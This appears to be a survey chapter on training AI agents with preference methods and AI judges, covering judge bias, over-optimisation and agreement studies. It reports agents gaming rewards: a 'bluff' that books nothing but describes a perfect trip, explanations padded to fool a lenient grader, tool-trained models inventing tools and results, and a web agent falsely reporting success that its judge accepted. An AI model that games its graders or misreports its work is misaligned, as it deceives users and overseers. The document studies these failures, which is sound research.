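"Unseen" tasks are variations missing from the training data, such as boiling lead instead of water. ETO did better in every column than SFT on the agent's own successes, which suggests that the failed attempts contained useful information despite the coarse credit assignment.

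However, the method depended heavily on the expert trajectories. When Song and colleagues skipped the initial imitation stage on WebShop, ETO lowered the untuned model's score from 17.9 to 12.5. Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts raised the score to 48.4, and adding ETO after that brought it to 51.2. Repeating ETO stopped helping after two rounds on WebShop and ScienceWorld and after one on ALFWorld. Song and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since every round used the same tasks and expert trajectories.

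ETO used no AI judge, so its results are evidence that preference training can improve agents, but they don't test whether AI judgements are good enough to supply the preferences. The same is true of many other published results labelled as DPO for agents. Song and colleagues do suggest using GPT-4 as a judge to find the first bad action in a failed attempt, so that training could target that action.

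### Alternative actions from the same state

A developer can avoid penalising the good steps in attempt B by comparing only actions taken from the same state. In the example, the developer would return to the jacket's page before step 3 and prefer "select M" to "select L". This requires a verdict on a single action.

Song and colleagues also replayed an expert's trajectory up to some step, let the agent choose the next action and used the final reward to judge that action. With the same training settings that had given 67.4 on WebShop, the score fell to 8.3. A lower learning rate and a stronger constraint to stay close to the reference policy raised it to 62.8, about the level of SFT. They suspect that the final reward was too inaccurate for judging a single action because later actions also affect it.

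*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) needs no such estimate because it treats the expert's action as correct. At each state in an expert trajectory, the current policy proposes four actions without executing them. The method discards any proposal that can't be parsed or that amounts to the same decision as the expert's, then pairs the expert's action with the most probable remaining proposal, which is the mistake the policy is most likely to make there. The loss is DPO over the tokens of these two actions, with $\beta$ reduced for long actions so that they don't dominate. Chen and Yuille also keep training the policy to imitate the expert, because DPO alone can lower the probability of both actions.

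An expert demonstration therefore determines which action is preferred, again without an AI judge. If attempt A is the demonstration and the policy tends to choose size L, the method trains the policy to prefer M over L at step 3 and ignores everything that happened later in B. But at step 5, the demonstrated action is looking at the photos. If the policy proposes checking the delivery cost instead, that useful check becomes the rejected action. The method treats every departure from the demonstration as a mistake, even one that would have worked as well or better.

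Chen and Yuille trained Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. Their clearest result comes from the retail part of τ-bench, in which an agent helps simulated shop customers over many turns. The 9B model completed 21.7% of tasks after SFT and 41.4% after Agentic-DPO. ETO reached only 20.9%, and its results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points. GRPO, which generates complete new attempts at every update, reached 40.0%, too close to Agentic-DPO's score to show which method is better. But a GRPO training step took 13.6 times as long as an SFT step, while an Agentic-DPO step took 1.6 times as long.

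On StableToolBench, a test of tool use, the 2B model scored 57.1% after SFT and 90.9% after the full Agentic-DPO method. The preference pairs account for only part of this gain, because the full method also rewrites each training example in several formats. SFT with these rewrites reached 83.4%, and Agentic-DPO without them reached 88.0%. On Mind2Web, which tests individual steps on websites, the 9B model got 45.6% of steps right after SFT, 56.8% after ETO and 64.4% after Agentic-DPO.

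Because all the pairs come from states in expert trajectories, the policy gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. In the shopping task, for example, the expert trajectories might not include a page with size L already selected, in which case the policy wouldn't learn to go back and change it.

#### Running the alternatives to the end

Ko and colleagues test the alternative actions instead of assuming they are wrong. Their method, Direct Diversity Optimization, starts from a successful trajectory and restores the environment to an intermediate state. A larger model proposes different actions from that state and continues each attempt to the end, where the environment marks it as a success or failure. Applied to attempt A, this would show that choosing L at step 3 leads to failure. It would also show that an agent can look at the photos or check the delivery cost at step 5 and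 still complete the purchase.

Pairing only successes with failures doesn't specify how the policy should divide probability between two actions that both work, and training can concentrate nearly all of it on one of them. Ko and colleagues therefore add pairs of successful actions with a soft target. They take the reference policy's probabilities for the successful actions, raise them to the power of 0.5 and rescale them to add up to 1. If the reference policy splits its probability between the photos and the delivery check 80:20, the target becomes about 67:33, which still favors the photos but keeps the delivery check available. For pairs of a success and a failure, they use the usual DPO loss.

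They used Qwen3-1.7B as the policy and a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to explore the alternatives. The tasks were BabyAI, which involves following instructions in a small grid world, BabaIsAI, a puzzle game whose rules the player can change, and WebShop. The table gives success rates:

| Training | BabyAI | BabaIsAI | WebShop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT starting point | 82% | 90% | 26% |
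| DPO on same-state branches | 84% | 94% | 26% |
| Direct Diversity Optimization on the same branches | 92% | 99% | 36% |

Using pairs that start from the same state helped even ordinary DPO. When trained on pairs from separate attempts, it reached 76% on BabyAI and 78% on BabaIsAI, both below the SFT model it started from. Learning from the failed branches also helped. Direct Diversity Optimization averaged 96% across the two benchmarks, while a model that only imitated the successful branches averaged 72% with 7.3 times as much training exposure.

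Keeping several successful routes also seems to help when something goes wrong. On BabyAI, the researchers replaced one action in a previously successful attempt with another valid action and let the policy continue. Policies trained with Direct Diversity Optimization still completed the task 75.2% of the time, compared with 69.7% for those trained with DPO.

These results suggest that step-level training needn't collapse as it did for Song and colleagues, though the models and most of the tasks differ. One plausible reason is that a strong model finished every branch. A weak agent may fail through a later mistake, which makes a good action look bad. But a strong model can recover from a bad action, for instance by correcting a wrong size, and the action then counts as a success. On BabyAI, success fell from 92% to 87% when a 35-billion-parameter model did the exploring.

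The environment supplies these verdicts, so they too contain no AI preference, although a language model chose and carried out the alternatives. The method also has to restore earlier states exactly, so Ko and colleagues exclude agents whose actions have irreversible side effects. For example, an agent could not make six different real purchases to find out which one was right.

#### Matching similar states

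A developer who can't restore a state may be able to match similar states in existing attempts. Truong and colleagues sample several attempts at a question and score each 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. They subtract up to 0.05 each for tool calls and length, then pair the highest- and lowest-scoring attempts. An algorithm lines up the two attempts' steps in order, matching states in which the agent planned the same action, used the same tool or had similar material in memory. The DPO-style loss compares the actions at each matched pair of states.

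An LLM judge decides whether each final answer is correct by checking it against a reference answer, not by choosing between attempts. In every matched pair, the loss still favours the action from the attempt with the higher final score. If the algorithm matched step 5 in the two shopping attempts, the loss would again favour looking at the photos over checking delivery. Even when all the sampled attempts fail, the scoring formula picks a winner, the attempt with the fewest calls and steps.

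### Tree search with a model's ranking

*Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) uses an AI judge to help choose individual actions. Its agent explores websites by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations. At each page, the policy proposes several actions and a language model judges how promising they are. The search follows some of them to the end of the task and passes the result back to every action on the path. A selection rule balances actions that have done well so far against ones the search has rarely tried.

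The researchers score each action with a weighted combination of the judge's score and the average result of the branches that followed it. They pair higher- and lower-scoring actions from the same page and train the policy on these pairs with DPO. DPO counts only the tokens in the agent's own plan, reasoning, browser command and explanation. The agent's history keeps its past actions but only the current web page, because a single page can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

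Suppose that at step 3 the search has completed four branches after each choice of size. Three of the M branches succeeded and none of the L branches did, so their average results are 0.75 and 0. If the judge gives M a score of 0.9 and L a score of 0.2, equal weights produce totals of 0.825 and 0.10. M would have ranked first even without the judge. Now suppose the search has completed only one branch for each size and both failed, M's because the agent later picked the wrong colour. The totals are then 0.45 and 0.10, and the whole difference comes from the judge. The judge has the most influence when the fewest branches have been completed, which is also when outcomes are least able to correct its errors.

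At step 5, a judge could also prefer checking the delivery cost to looking at photos, even though both branches end in a correct purchase. Success labels alone can't capture that preference, and training on a demonstration that contains the photo step would teach the agent the opposite one.

Putta and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B to book restaurants on a real reservations site. Before this training, the model succeeded in 18.6% of attempts. After one day of autonomous data collection and training, it succeeded in 81.7%, and adding search at test time raised the rate to 95.4%. On WebShop, the method consistently did better than imitation and than SFT on successful attempts.

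Tree search, recorded outcomes and DPO also helped the trained model and could account for much of the jump from 18.6% to 81.7%, so the jump doesn't isolate the effect of AI feedback. Putta and colleagues report that adding the model's feedback to the search meaningfully improved the agent's success rate. This is better evidence for AI judgement than the overall jump, but it concerns the search, not what the policy learned from the pairs. Agent Q also combines AI judgements with recorded successes and failures, whereas some other agents are trained with an AI judge as the main reward.

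The search needs a way to undo actions, which real websites don't always offer. Putta and colleagues also warn that autonomous exploration is risky where a mistake could send money or reveal private information. The search is also expensive. *ExACT* (2024) reports that agents using a similar search consumed nearly ten times as many tokens as an agent that reasons and acts one step at a time. *ExACT* uses a debate between models to help evaluate each state, then trains GPT-4o to imitate either the search's best actions or its whole exploration, so it uses AI judgement without forming preference pairs.

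### Training an agent not to invent tools

Developers can also build preference pairs to correct a particular fault. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) did this for an agent that called made-up tools. They had trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to reason and call tools, following a published recipe called ReCall. Training raised the model's reward on held-out tool tasks from 0.22 to 0.45, but also made it far more likely to call tools that didn't exist, make up their results or use an irrelevant tool.

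To correct this, the researchers built two kinds of preference pair. When the necessary tool was missing, they preferred an admission that it was missing to a made-up call and result. When the tool was available, they preferred a correct call to a needless refusal, so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything. They also tested instructing the model not to use any tool that the prompt didn't provide.

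| Model | Invented or misused tools when none was available | The same when only an irrelevant tool was available | Task reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After tool training | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| With the added instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| After DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

DPO removed a large part of the problem, but the agent still invented or misused tools more often than the original model. DPO also reduced the reward by nearly half of what tool training had added (0.11 of 0.23 points).

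In this experiment, the researchers chose which kind of response to prefer based on whether the necessary tool was available, so it doesn't test AI preferences either. They used an LLM judge, DeepSeek-R1, only afterwards, to measure how often the models invented or misused tools, and checked a sample of its verdicts by hand.

One DPO experiment on one 7B model can't establish Yin and colleagues' conclusion that reducing these errors unavoidably makes the agent less useful. A different balance between the two kinds of pair might have preserved more of the task reward. Their test also covers single tool calls, not long tasks in which an agent could notice a missing tool and find another way.

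## Theory: what errors in the judgements do to the trained model

Every method described so far trains the policy towards the outputs the labels favour, even where the judge was wrong. The harm from these errors depends largely on whether they are random or consistently favour the same kind of output.

### Random flips and steady biases

Suppose careful raters would prefer attempt A to attempt B with probability $p$. The judge would give the same verdicts, except that it reverses a random share $e$ of them. A label then favours A either because the careful verdict was A and the judge kept it, or because the verdict was B and the judge reversed it:

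$$p_{\text{obs}}=(1-e)\,p+e\,(1-p)=(1-2e)\,p+e$$

With $p=0.8$ and $e=0.2$, the labels favour A 68% of the time instead of 80%, so A is still ahead but by less. Since $p_{\text{obs}}-\tfrac12=(1-2e)(p-\tfrac12)$, the order stays the same at any flip rate below one half.

More labels can make up for the lost signal. Here the flips shrink A's lead to 60% of its original size. The number of labels needed to detect a lead is inversely proportional to its square, so the developer needs roughly $1/0.6^2\approx2.8$ times as many. Flips also compress strong preferences more than weak ones, because even an attempt that everyone prefers wins only 80% of the labels. A developer who knows $e$ can correct this compression by solving the equation for $p$.

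A steady bias has a different effect, because the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each output's reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ before rescaling. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the judge adds 0.2 to the score of every output with a worthless feature, such as the travel agent's cheerful closing message. This bonus multiplies the odds of the feature by $\exp(0.2/0.1)\approx7.4$, compared with training on the same scores without it. If 20% of outputs would otherwise have had the cheerful message, about 65% now do.

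This bias is easy to miss in the labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a bonus of 0.2 means the judge picks the cheerful one of two otherwise equal attempts 55% of the time. But if the reference policy was equally likely to produce either attempt, the best policy produces the cheerful one 88% of the time. Collecting more labels only makes the reward model's estimate of the 0.2 bonus more precise.

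The flips in the first example did not change the order of the outputs because they affected all outputs equally. If a judge reverses its verdict more often when a long answer should lose, it is biased towards long answers, even if each reversal looks random.

### Why the labels alone can't reveal the bias

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge's bonus for elaborate answers cannot be estimated from its comparisons and subtracted without further information. The paper models an answer's apparent quality as $\theta_i+c\,x_i$, where $\theta_i$ is its true quality, $x_i$ is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the bonus. Adding any amount to the true quality of all elaborate answers and subtracting the same amount from $c$ leaves every predicted comparison unchanged. If elaborate answers score 0.2 higher, for example, the comparisons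 cannot show whether they are 0.2 better or the judge likes elaboration.

Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges. Every value of $c$ fitted the data equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons didn't narrow down $c$. Position bias is an exception, because researchers can show the judge the same pair in both orders.

A statistical correction for elaboration needs an assumption, usually that elaborate answers are no better on average. Xu and colleagues tested this with answers assembled from true and false statements, adding empty elaboration independently of quality. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, an uncorrected ranking found half of the five best answers, and further comparisons didn't help. The correction raised this to 82%, but the researchers had designed the test so that its assumption was true. When better answers are also more elaborate, the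 correction removes some of the credit for quality. In their tests, it began to do harm once the correlation between quality and elaboration passed a threshold, which was between 0.22 and 0.60 depending on the set-up.

To resolve the ambiguity, they suggest either checking on a few trusted labels whether the correction helps, or showing the judge the same content in a plain and an elaborate version. Their study concerns ranking answers, but the ambiguity also applies to reward models, because developers usually fit them with the same Bradley–Terry formula.

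### Over-optimisation

A policy trained hard enough against an imperfect judge can get worse while its measured reward keeps rising. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. A small example shows how the peak and the fall arise. Suppose the travel agent can produce three kinds of attempt:

- An ordinary attempt has a true quality of 0, and the judge scores it 0.
- The old-town booking has a true quality of 1, and the judge scores it 1.
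- A bluff books nothing but describes a perfect trip. Its true quality is −1, and the judge scores it 1.5.

The reference policy produces these in 89.9%, 10% and 0.1% of cases. The formula for the best policy then gives:

| $\beta$ | Old-town bookings | Bluffs | Judge's average score | Average true quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| before training | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 23.1% | 0.4% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
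| 0.5 | 44.6% | 1.2% | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 84.6% | 10.3% | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 40.2% | 59.7% | 1.30 | −0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 1.50 | −0.99 |

As the penalty weakens, the policy shifts first to old-town bookings, which are common enough to dominate, and later to bluffs. Testing the judge beforehand would probably not have exposed the problem, since 300 attempts from the starting policy have a 74% chance of containing no bluffs. A strong penalty keeps bluffs rare but also prevents much of the possible improvement.

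Random label errors can have the same effect when labels are limited. They leave fixed mistakes in the reward model that the policy can exploit until the developer collects new labels.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the curve in 2023, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model as the "gold" standard in place of people, trained other reward models on its labels and optimised policies against those. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For reinforcement learning, the change in gold reward roughly followed

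$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

and for sampling several outputs and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, it followed $R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$. The constants $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the curve to each set-up. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d=\exp(a/b-1)$, about 37% of the distance at which the whole gain is gone. This is a fit to experiments on single answers with a fixed reward model, and the gold standard was itself a learned model. It doesn't tell a developer in advance where true quality will peak for a new judge or for an agent.

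A newer experiment compares random and one-sided grading errors against an exact standard. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked an action. They could compute exactly which facts determined each decision. One faulty grader checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, so citing irrelevant facts didn't lower the score. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when three mattered. The grader's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true score to an average of 0.871.

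Random errors in reading the cited facts weakened learning without teaching the model to pad. At the same rate of ranking errors, graders that scored too generously did more damage than those that scored too harshly. The pattern recurred in replications, but the amount of damage varied. An LLM judge did no harm on this task because it largely preserved the correct ranking.

### How training can amplify accepted errors

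The bluff became more common because the judge scored it above the good attempt. A bad output can also become more common when the judge scores it the same as a good one. Under the formula for the best policy, equal rewards keep the ratio between two outputs the same as in the reference policy, but the updates during training can change that ratio.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse these updates for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check gives each output a reward of 1 or 0. They assume that the check accepts every correct output and also some wrong ones. Let $g$ be the probability that the policy produces a correct output and $h$ the probability that it produces an accepted error. In the simplest case, the policy has one output of each kind (correct, accepted error and rejected) and a separate parameter for each.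 The logarithm of $h/g$ then changes at the rate

$$(1-g-h)(h-g)$$

so whichever of the two accepted outputs is already more common gains ground. The policy samples it more often and therefore collects more reward for it.

In a neural network the outputs share parameters, which adds a second influence. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which the parameters must move to make correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs more likely, and let $q=h/(g+h)$ be the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. This share grows exactly when

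$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2>0$$

The second term is never negative, and it increases with $q$ if the directions stay the same, so accepted errors can lead to more accepted errors. The first term can be positive or negative. It is positive if the change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct outputs. For example, learning to write complete, confident final reports might make an agent's false reports more likely than its honest ones.

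A policy can improve even when a growing share of its accepted outputs are wrong. Suppose the check accepts 50% of outputs at first and a fifth of those are wrong, so 40% of all outputs are correct. If acceptance rises to 90% and two fifths of the accepted outputs are wrong, 54% of all outputs are correct. If three fifths are wrong, only 36% are correct, although the reward has risen by the same amount.

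Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can reliably detect accepted errors from the training record alone, even if it includes every output, reward and gradient, because training would have produced the same record if all accepted outputs had been correct. Detecting them requires outside information, such as knowledge of the task or an audit that reveals whether certain accepted outputs are correct. Their correction uses audits to lower the probability of known errors, after removing the part of the update that would change the overall acceptance rate.

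They tested this with a 0.5-billion-parameter model that had to replace digits in a sequence, and a check that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a wrong answer with the right last two digits, and the researchers had first trained the model on a mixture that included such errors. After GRPO, the check accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter.

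The theory assumes a fixed check, a fixed notion of correctness and idealised, noise-free updates. There is a fixed answer to whether an agent booked the requested dates, but there may not be one to whether it chose the nicer hotel, and then "accepted error" has no clear meaning. The main results also leave out that an LLM judge can reject good work.

### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

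A small human-labelled sample can reveal a judge's average error. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of 10,000 attempts. On 200 similar attempts that people have also checked, the judge accepts 68% and the people accept 55%. The judge's acceptance rate is 13 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for the large set is 57%. Statisticians call this method *prediction-powered inference*.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the idea to DPO. They compute the ordinary DPO loss on the many AI labels, then use $n$ human-labelled pairs, which the judge labels as well, to estimate how far the AI labels distort it:

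$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corrected}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{AI}}-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\big[\ell_i(\text{AI label})-\ell_i(\text{human label})\big]$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the DPO loss for pair $i$. The bracket is zero when the two labels agree. When they disagree, it equals the policy's margin in favour of the output that people preferred. In the earlier table of DPO losses, for example, the loss was 0.974 with the wrong label and 0.474 with the correct one, a difference equal to the margin of 0.5. Subtracting the bracket therefore favours a wider margin. With very few human pairs, a flexible policy could widen the margin too far by memorising the disagreements.

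The weight $w_i$ matters when the human-labelled pairs come from different models than the AI-labelled ones. It counts a pair more heavily if the models behind the AI-labelled data would have produced it more often. The correction depends on accurate weights, human-labelled pairs that cover the same kinds of output, and correct human labels. Like DPO, it also relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption. Xia and colleagues' second method avoids that assumption by estimating preference probabilities directly. They report that in tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, both methods came close to the results of training on human labels alone.

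A correction that works on one mix of comparisons can fail on another. Suppose a judge overrates long answers by 0.1 on coding questions and underrates them by 0.1 on travel questions. In an even mix the errors cancel and the judge looks unbiased, but if the developer then collects 80% coding questions, the judge overrates long answers by 0.06 on average. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, show that this can happen whenever developers select the most informative pairs for labelling, because the selection changes the mix. They therefore estimate human preferences and the judge's deviations from them together, and choose pairs that help separate the two. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, this reduced their estimate of the policy's loss by 29.1% compared with a selection rule that ignored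 the deviations.

#### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, derive a limit on the savings for a related task, estimating how often a model's outputs are good. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, unlimited free verdicts from the judge are worth at most a multiplication of the true labels by

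$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

They then prove that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge is right no more often than the model's outputs are good. The factor is then at most 2, so a developer who would have needed 1,000 human labels still needs at least 500.

The savings can be much smaller. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are good, and a judge accepts 87.5% of the good ones and half of the bad ones. The judge then accepts 80% of all answers, which matches the true share of good ones, and its verdicts are correct 80% of the time. But $\rho$ is only 0.375 and the factor is 1.16, so the developer still needs about 860 of the 1,000 labels. The 80% agreement rate is weak evidence of the judge's usefulness, because a judge that accepted every answer would have the same rate.

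In Dorner and colleagues' tests on multiple-choice questions and chat answers, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged a much weaker one. The limit rises when judging is easier than doing the task, up to 4 for a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model. The proof covers estimating a score from randomly sampled items, not training a policy, so it doesn't show that AI labels can replace at most half of the human labels in training. But a developer who uses human labels to estimate a judge's bias before training faces much the same problem, which is hardest when the policy is as capable as the judge.

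### The same errors in human labels

These derivations apply to human judges as well as AI ones. A tired rater who clicks the wrong button produces random flips. Raters who all favor confident or long answers produce a bias, and adding more raters with the same preference doesn't remove it. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit also applies to poorly instructed crowdworkers whose labels are used in place of experts' labels.

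Human labels also vary because people want different things. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one annotator to the next. The usual reward model treats all this variation as noise around one shared score. Pooled labels that show a 68% preference for A could come from people who favour A 80% of the time with a fifth of their labels flipped, or from a population in which 68% reliably want A and 32% reliably want B.

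Training on pooled labels can produce a policy that rarely follows the minority's preference. If 60% of users want the cheapest hotel and 40% want the most central one, the best policy with $\beta=0.1$ chooses the cheap hotel 98% of the time, the same result as for the judge's label of 0.6 earlier. Collecting more labels would confirm the 60:40 split and lead to the same policy.

Sometimes no single score can represent the group at all. Zeng and colleagues note that a reward function requires preferences that are complete, so that people can compare any two outputs, and transitive, so that preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C. Suppose three travellers rank a cheap, a central and a quick trip as follows:

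| Traveller | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | cheap | central | quick |
| 2 | central | quick | cheap |
| 3 | quick | cheap | central |

Two of the three travellers prefer the cheap trip to the central one, two prefer the central trip to the quick one, and two prefer the quick trip to the cheap one. Each traveller's preferences are consistent, but no set of scores reproduces the majority's choices. If each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three trips the same score and predicts a 50:50 split for every pair, although the real split is always 2 to 1.

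An AI judge asked for one verdict per pair can apply one ranking consistently, but it doesn't resolve such conflicts, because someone still has to decide whose ranking it should apply. With human raters, a developer can separate error from disagreement by showing the same people the same pairs again. Raters who reverse their own verdicts are adding noise, but two raters who keep disagreeing with each other probably want different things.

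## Agreement studies: AI judges compared with human raters

In an agreement study, people and an LLM judge label the same outputs. Researchers then compare how often the judge agrees with people to how often people agree with each other. If two careful raters agree on 63% of pairs, a judge that agrees with one of them on 61% does about as well as another person would.

How researchers combine the human labels affects the comparison. Some use a majority vote, and others use a label the raters agreed on after discussion. Both kinds of label are easier to match than a single rater's, because voting or discussion removes some individual mistakes. A judge can therefore agree with the group's label more often than two raters agree with each other, even if the judge is worse than either of them.

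Raw agreement also depends on how common each label is. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts from raw agreement the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label, and divides the result by the largest possible gain over chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

### Chat answers

The best-known result comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which compared AI judges with 58 experts on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and with thousands of users of the Chatbot Arena site. Strong judges such as GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. That figure is now historical, because both the judges and the answers they compare have changed a great deal.

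Agreement was lower in *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), which used a weaker judge and closer pairs. Four people and GPT-3.5-Turbo compared 500 pairs of answers, with "equal" as a third option. The majority label from three of the people served as the reference. The fourth person agreed with it 62.7% of the time and GPT-3.5-Turbo 60.5%, counting half a match when only one of the two labels was "equal". All the answers came from one small model, which probably made many pairs hard to separate.

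Bansal and colleagues also asked for ratings, in which the rater scores each answer separately from 1 to 7. They turned the ratings into comparisons and checked them against the direct rankings of the same pairs:

| Rating compared with ranking | GPT-3.5-Turbo | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same result | 42% | 41% |
| One gives a winner, the other a tie | 49% | 45% |
| Opposite winners | 9% | 14% |

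The two formats therefore disagreed on almost 60% of pairs, both for people and for the model. Most of these disagreements involve a tie in one format, which is a milder conflict than opposite winners. GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings produced many ties because it gave most answers a 5 or a 6. In the rankings, the researchers also recorded a tie whenever the model's choice changed with the order of the answers. But among pairs with a winner in both formats, the winners differed 38% of the time for the model and 34% for people.

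Human raters even favored a different trained system depending on whether they compared answers directly or rated them separately. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from the starting model. When people compared the picks directly with another model's answers, the reward model trained on rankings had raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated the answers separately, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on rankings and 5 for the one trained on ratings. A study that reports agreement with "human preference" is therefore measuring agreement with people's answers to one form of question.

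On harder questions, the judge may have to work out the right answer before it can choose. Tan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. A GPT-4o judge, told to write its own answer before analysing the two candidates, chose correctly in 56.57% of cases, only slightly better than guessing. Newer judges probably do better. The test measured correctness, not agreement with people, but it shows why an 80% agreement rate on ordinary chat questions doesn't carry over to expert work.

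### Web agents

Judges of agents usually decide whether an attempt succeeded, rather than which of two attempts is better. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) contains 1,302 trajectories from four models working on websites, including shops, forums and office software. Six experts on web agents labelled them for success, side effects and pointless repetition. A second expert labelled only the GPT-4o agent's attempts on the WebArena tasks and agreed with the first on success in 89.3% of cases, so agreement may differ for the other agents and sites.

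Lù and colleagues tested twelve judges. Most read the agent's actions and reasoning together with the final page, either as a screenshot or as an *accessibility tree*, a text description of the page's elements. They also scored the programs that web benchmarks normally use to check success:

| Grader | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o judge with the accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% |
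| Rule-based checks | 83.8% | 55.9% |

No judge's precision exceeded 69.8%, so at least 30% of the attempts each judge accepted were failures. The rule-based checks accepted fewer failures but missed nearly half of the successes. In one task, for example, an agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. It answered Acadia National Park in a full sentence, and the rule-based check rejected the answer because it accepted only the park's name.

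These errors distort the measured success rates in opposite directions. The GPT-4o agent succeeded in 42.3% of its WebArena tasks according to experts, 50.0% according to the GPT-4o judge and 25.6% according to the rules. The Qwen2.5-VL agent also scored higher than the GPT-4o agent on WebArena under the rules, but the experts ranked the GPT-4o agent higher.

The judges made some mistakes because they relied on the agent's account of its work. In one task, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and marked the attempt as successful. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only added it to the cart, but the judge described it as purchased.

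Giving an AI judge more information didn't always improve its precision. GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% with only a final screenshot, and adding the accessibility tree lowered this to 62.1%. Lù and colleagues suggest that the extra material distracts the judge.

#### Side effects

The judges did far worse at spotting side effects, such as an agent buying products the user hadn't asked for, with precision between 6.6% and 14.1%. GPT-4o with the accessibility tree caught 91.7% of the real side effects, but only 7.7% of its warnings were right. These percentages imply that experts found side effects in 72 of the 1,106 test trajectories, while GPT-4o reported them in roughly 860. A developer who deducted reward for each warning would mostly penalise harmless behaviour. The same judge detected repetition with 80.4% precision and 96.9% recall, so its low precision on side effects doesn't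 reflect a general inability to read trajectories.

### Phone agents

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) carried out a similar study on Android phones in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. Their benchmark, MobileJudgeBench, contains 931 trajectories from four agents across 68 apps. Two to four graduate students independently labelled each trajectory, and pairs agreed 88.4% of the time on average. They resolved disagreements by discussion. By the final labels, 52.8% of the trajectories were successful.

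The researchers combined six ways of presenting a trajectory with five models to make 30 judges. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The best judge was Gemini 3 Flash with a simple prompt and up to 48 screenshots spread evenly over the attempt.

The judge's 90.9% measures agreement with the final label, while the human 88.4% measures agreement between individual annotators, so the two scores don't show that the judge outperformed the annotators. If two annotators disagree on 11.6% of trajectories and each concedes half of those cases, each differs from the final label only 5.8% of the time. A single annotator compared with the final label, as the judge was, would then score about 94%.

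Elaborate procedures often did no better than the simple prompt. One method first had the model list the states an agent must pass through, then checked each one. It scored between 78.1% and 83.7%, depending on the model, while the simple prompt scored between 84.9% and 90.9%. Image quality also mattered. At about the same cost, GPT-5-mini scored 91.2% with 16 fairly sharp screenshots and 86.6% with 192 very small ones.

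#### Strict and permissive judges

Two judges with similar accuracy can make opposite mistakes. The following pair comes from Wang, Gu and colleagues' results, and the false-positive rates follow from their other figures:

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini, checking a list of required states | 78.1% | 92.3% | 63.8% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, viewing all screenshots | 80.1% | 73.3% | 98.2% | 40% |

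The strict judge rejects more than a third of the successful attempts. The permissive judge rejects almost none of them but accepts two fifths of the failed attempts.

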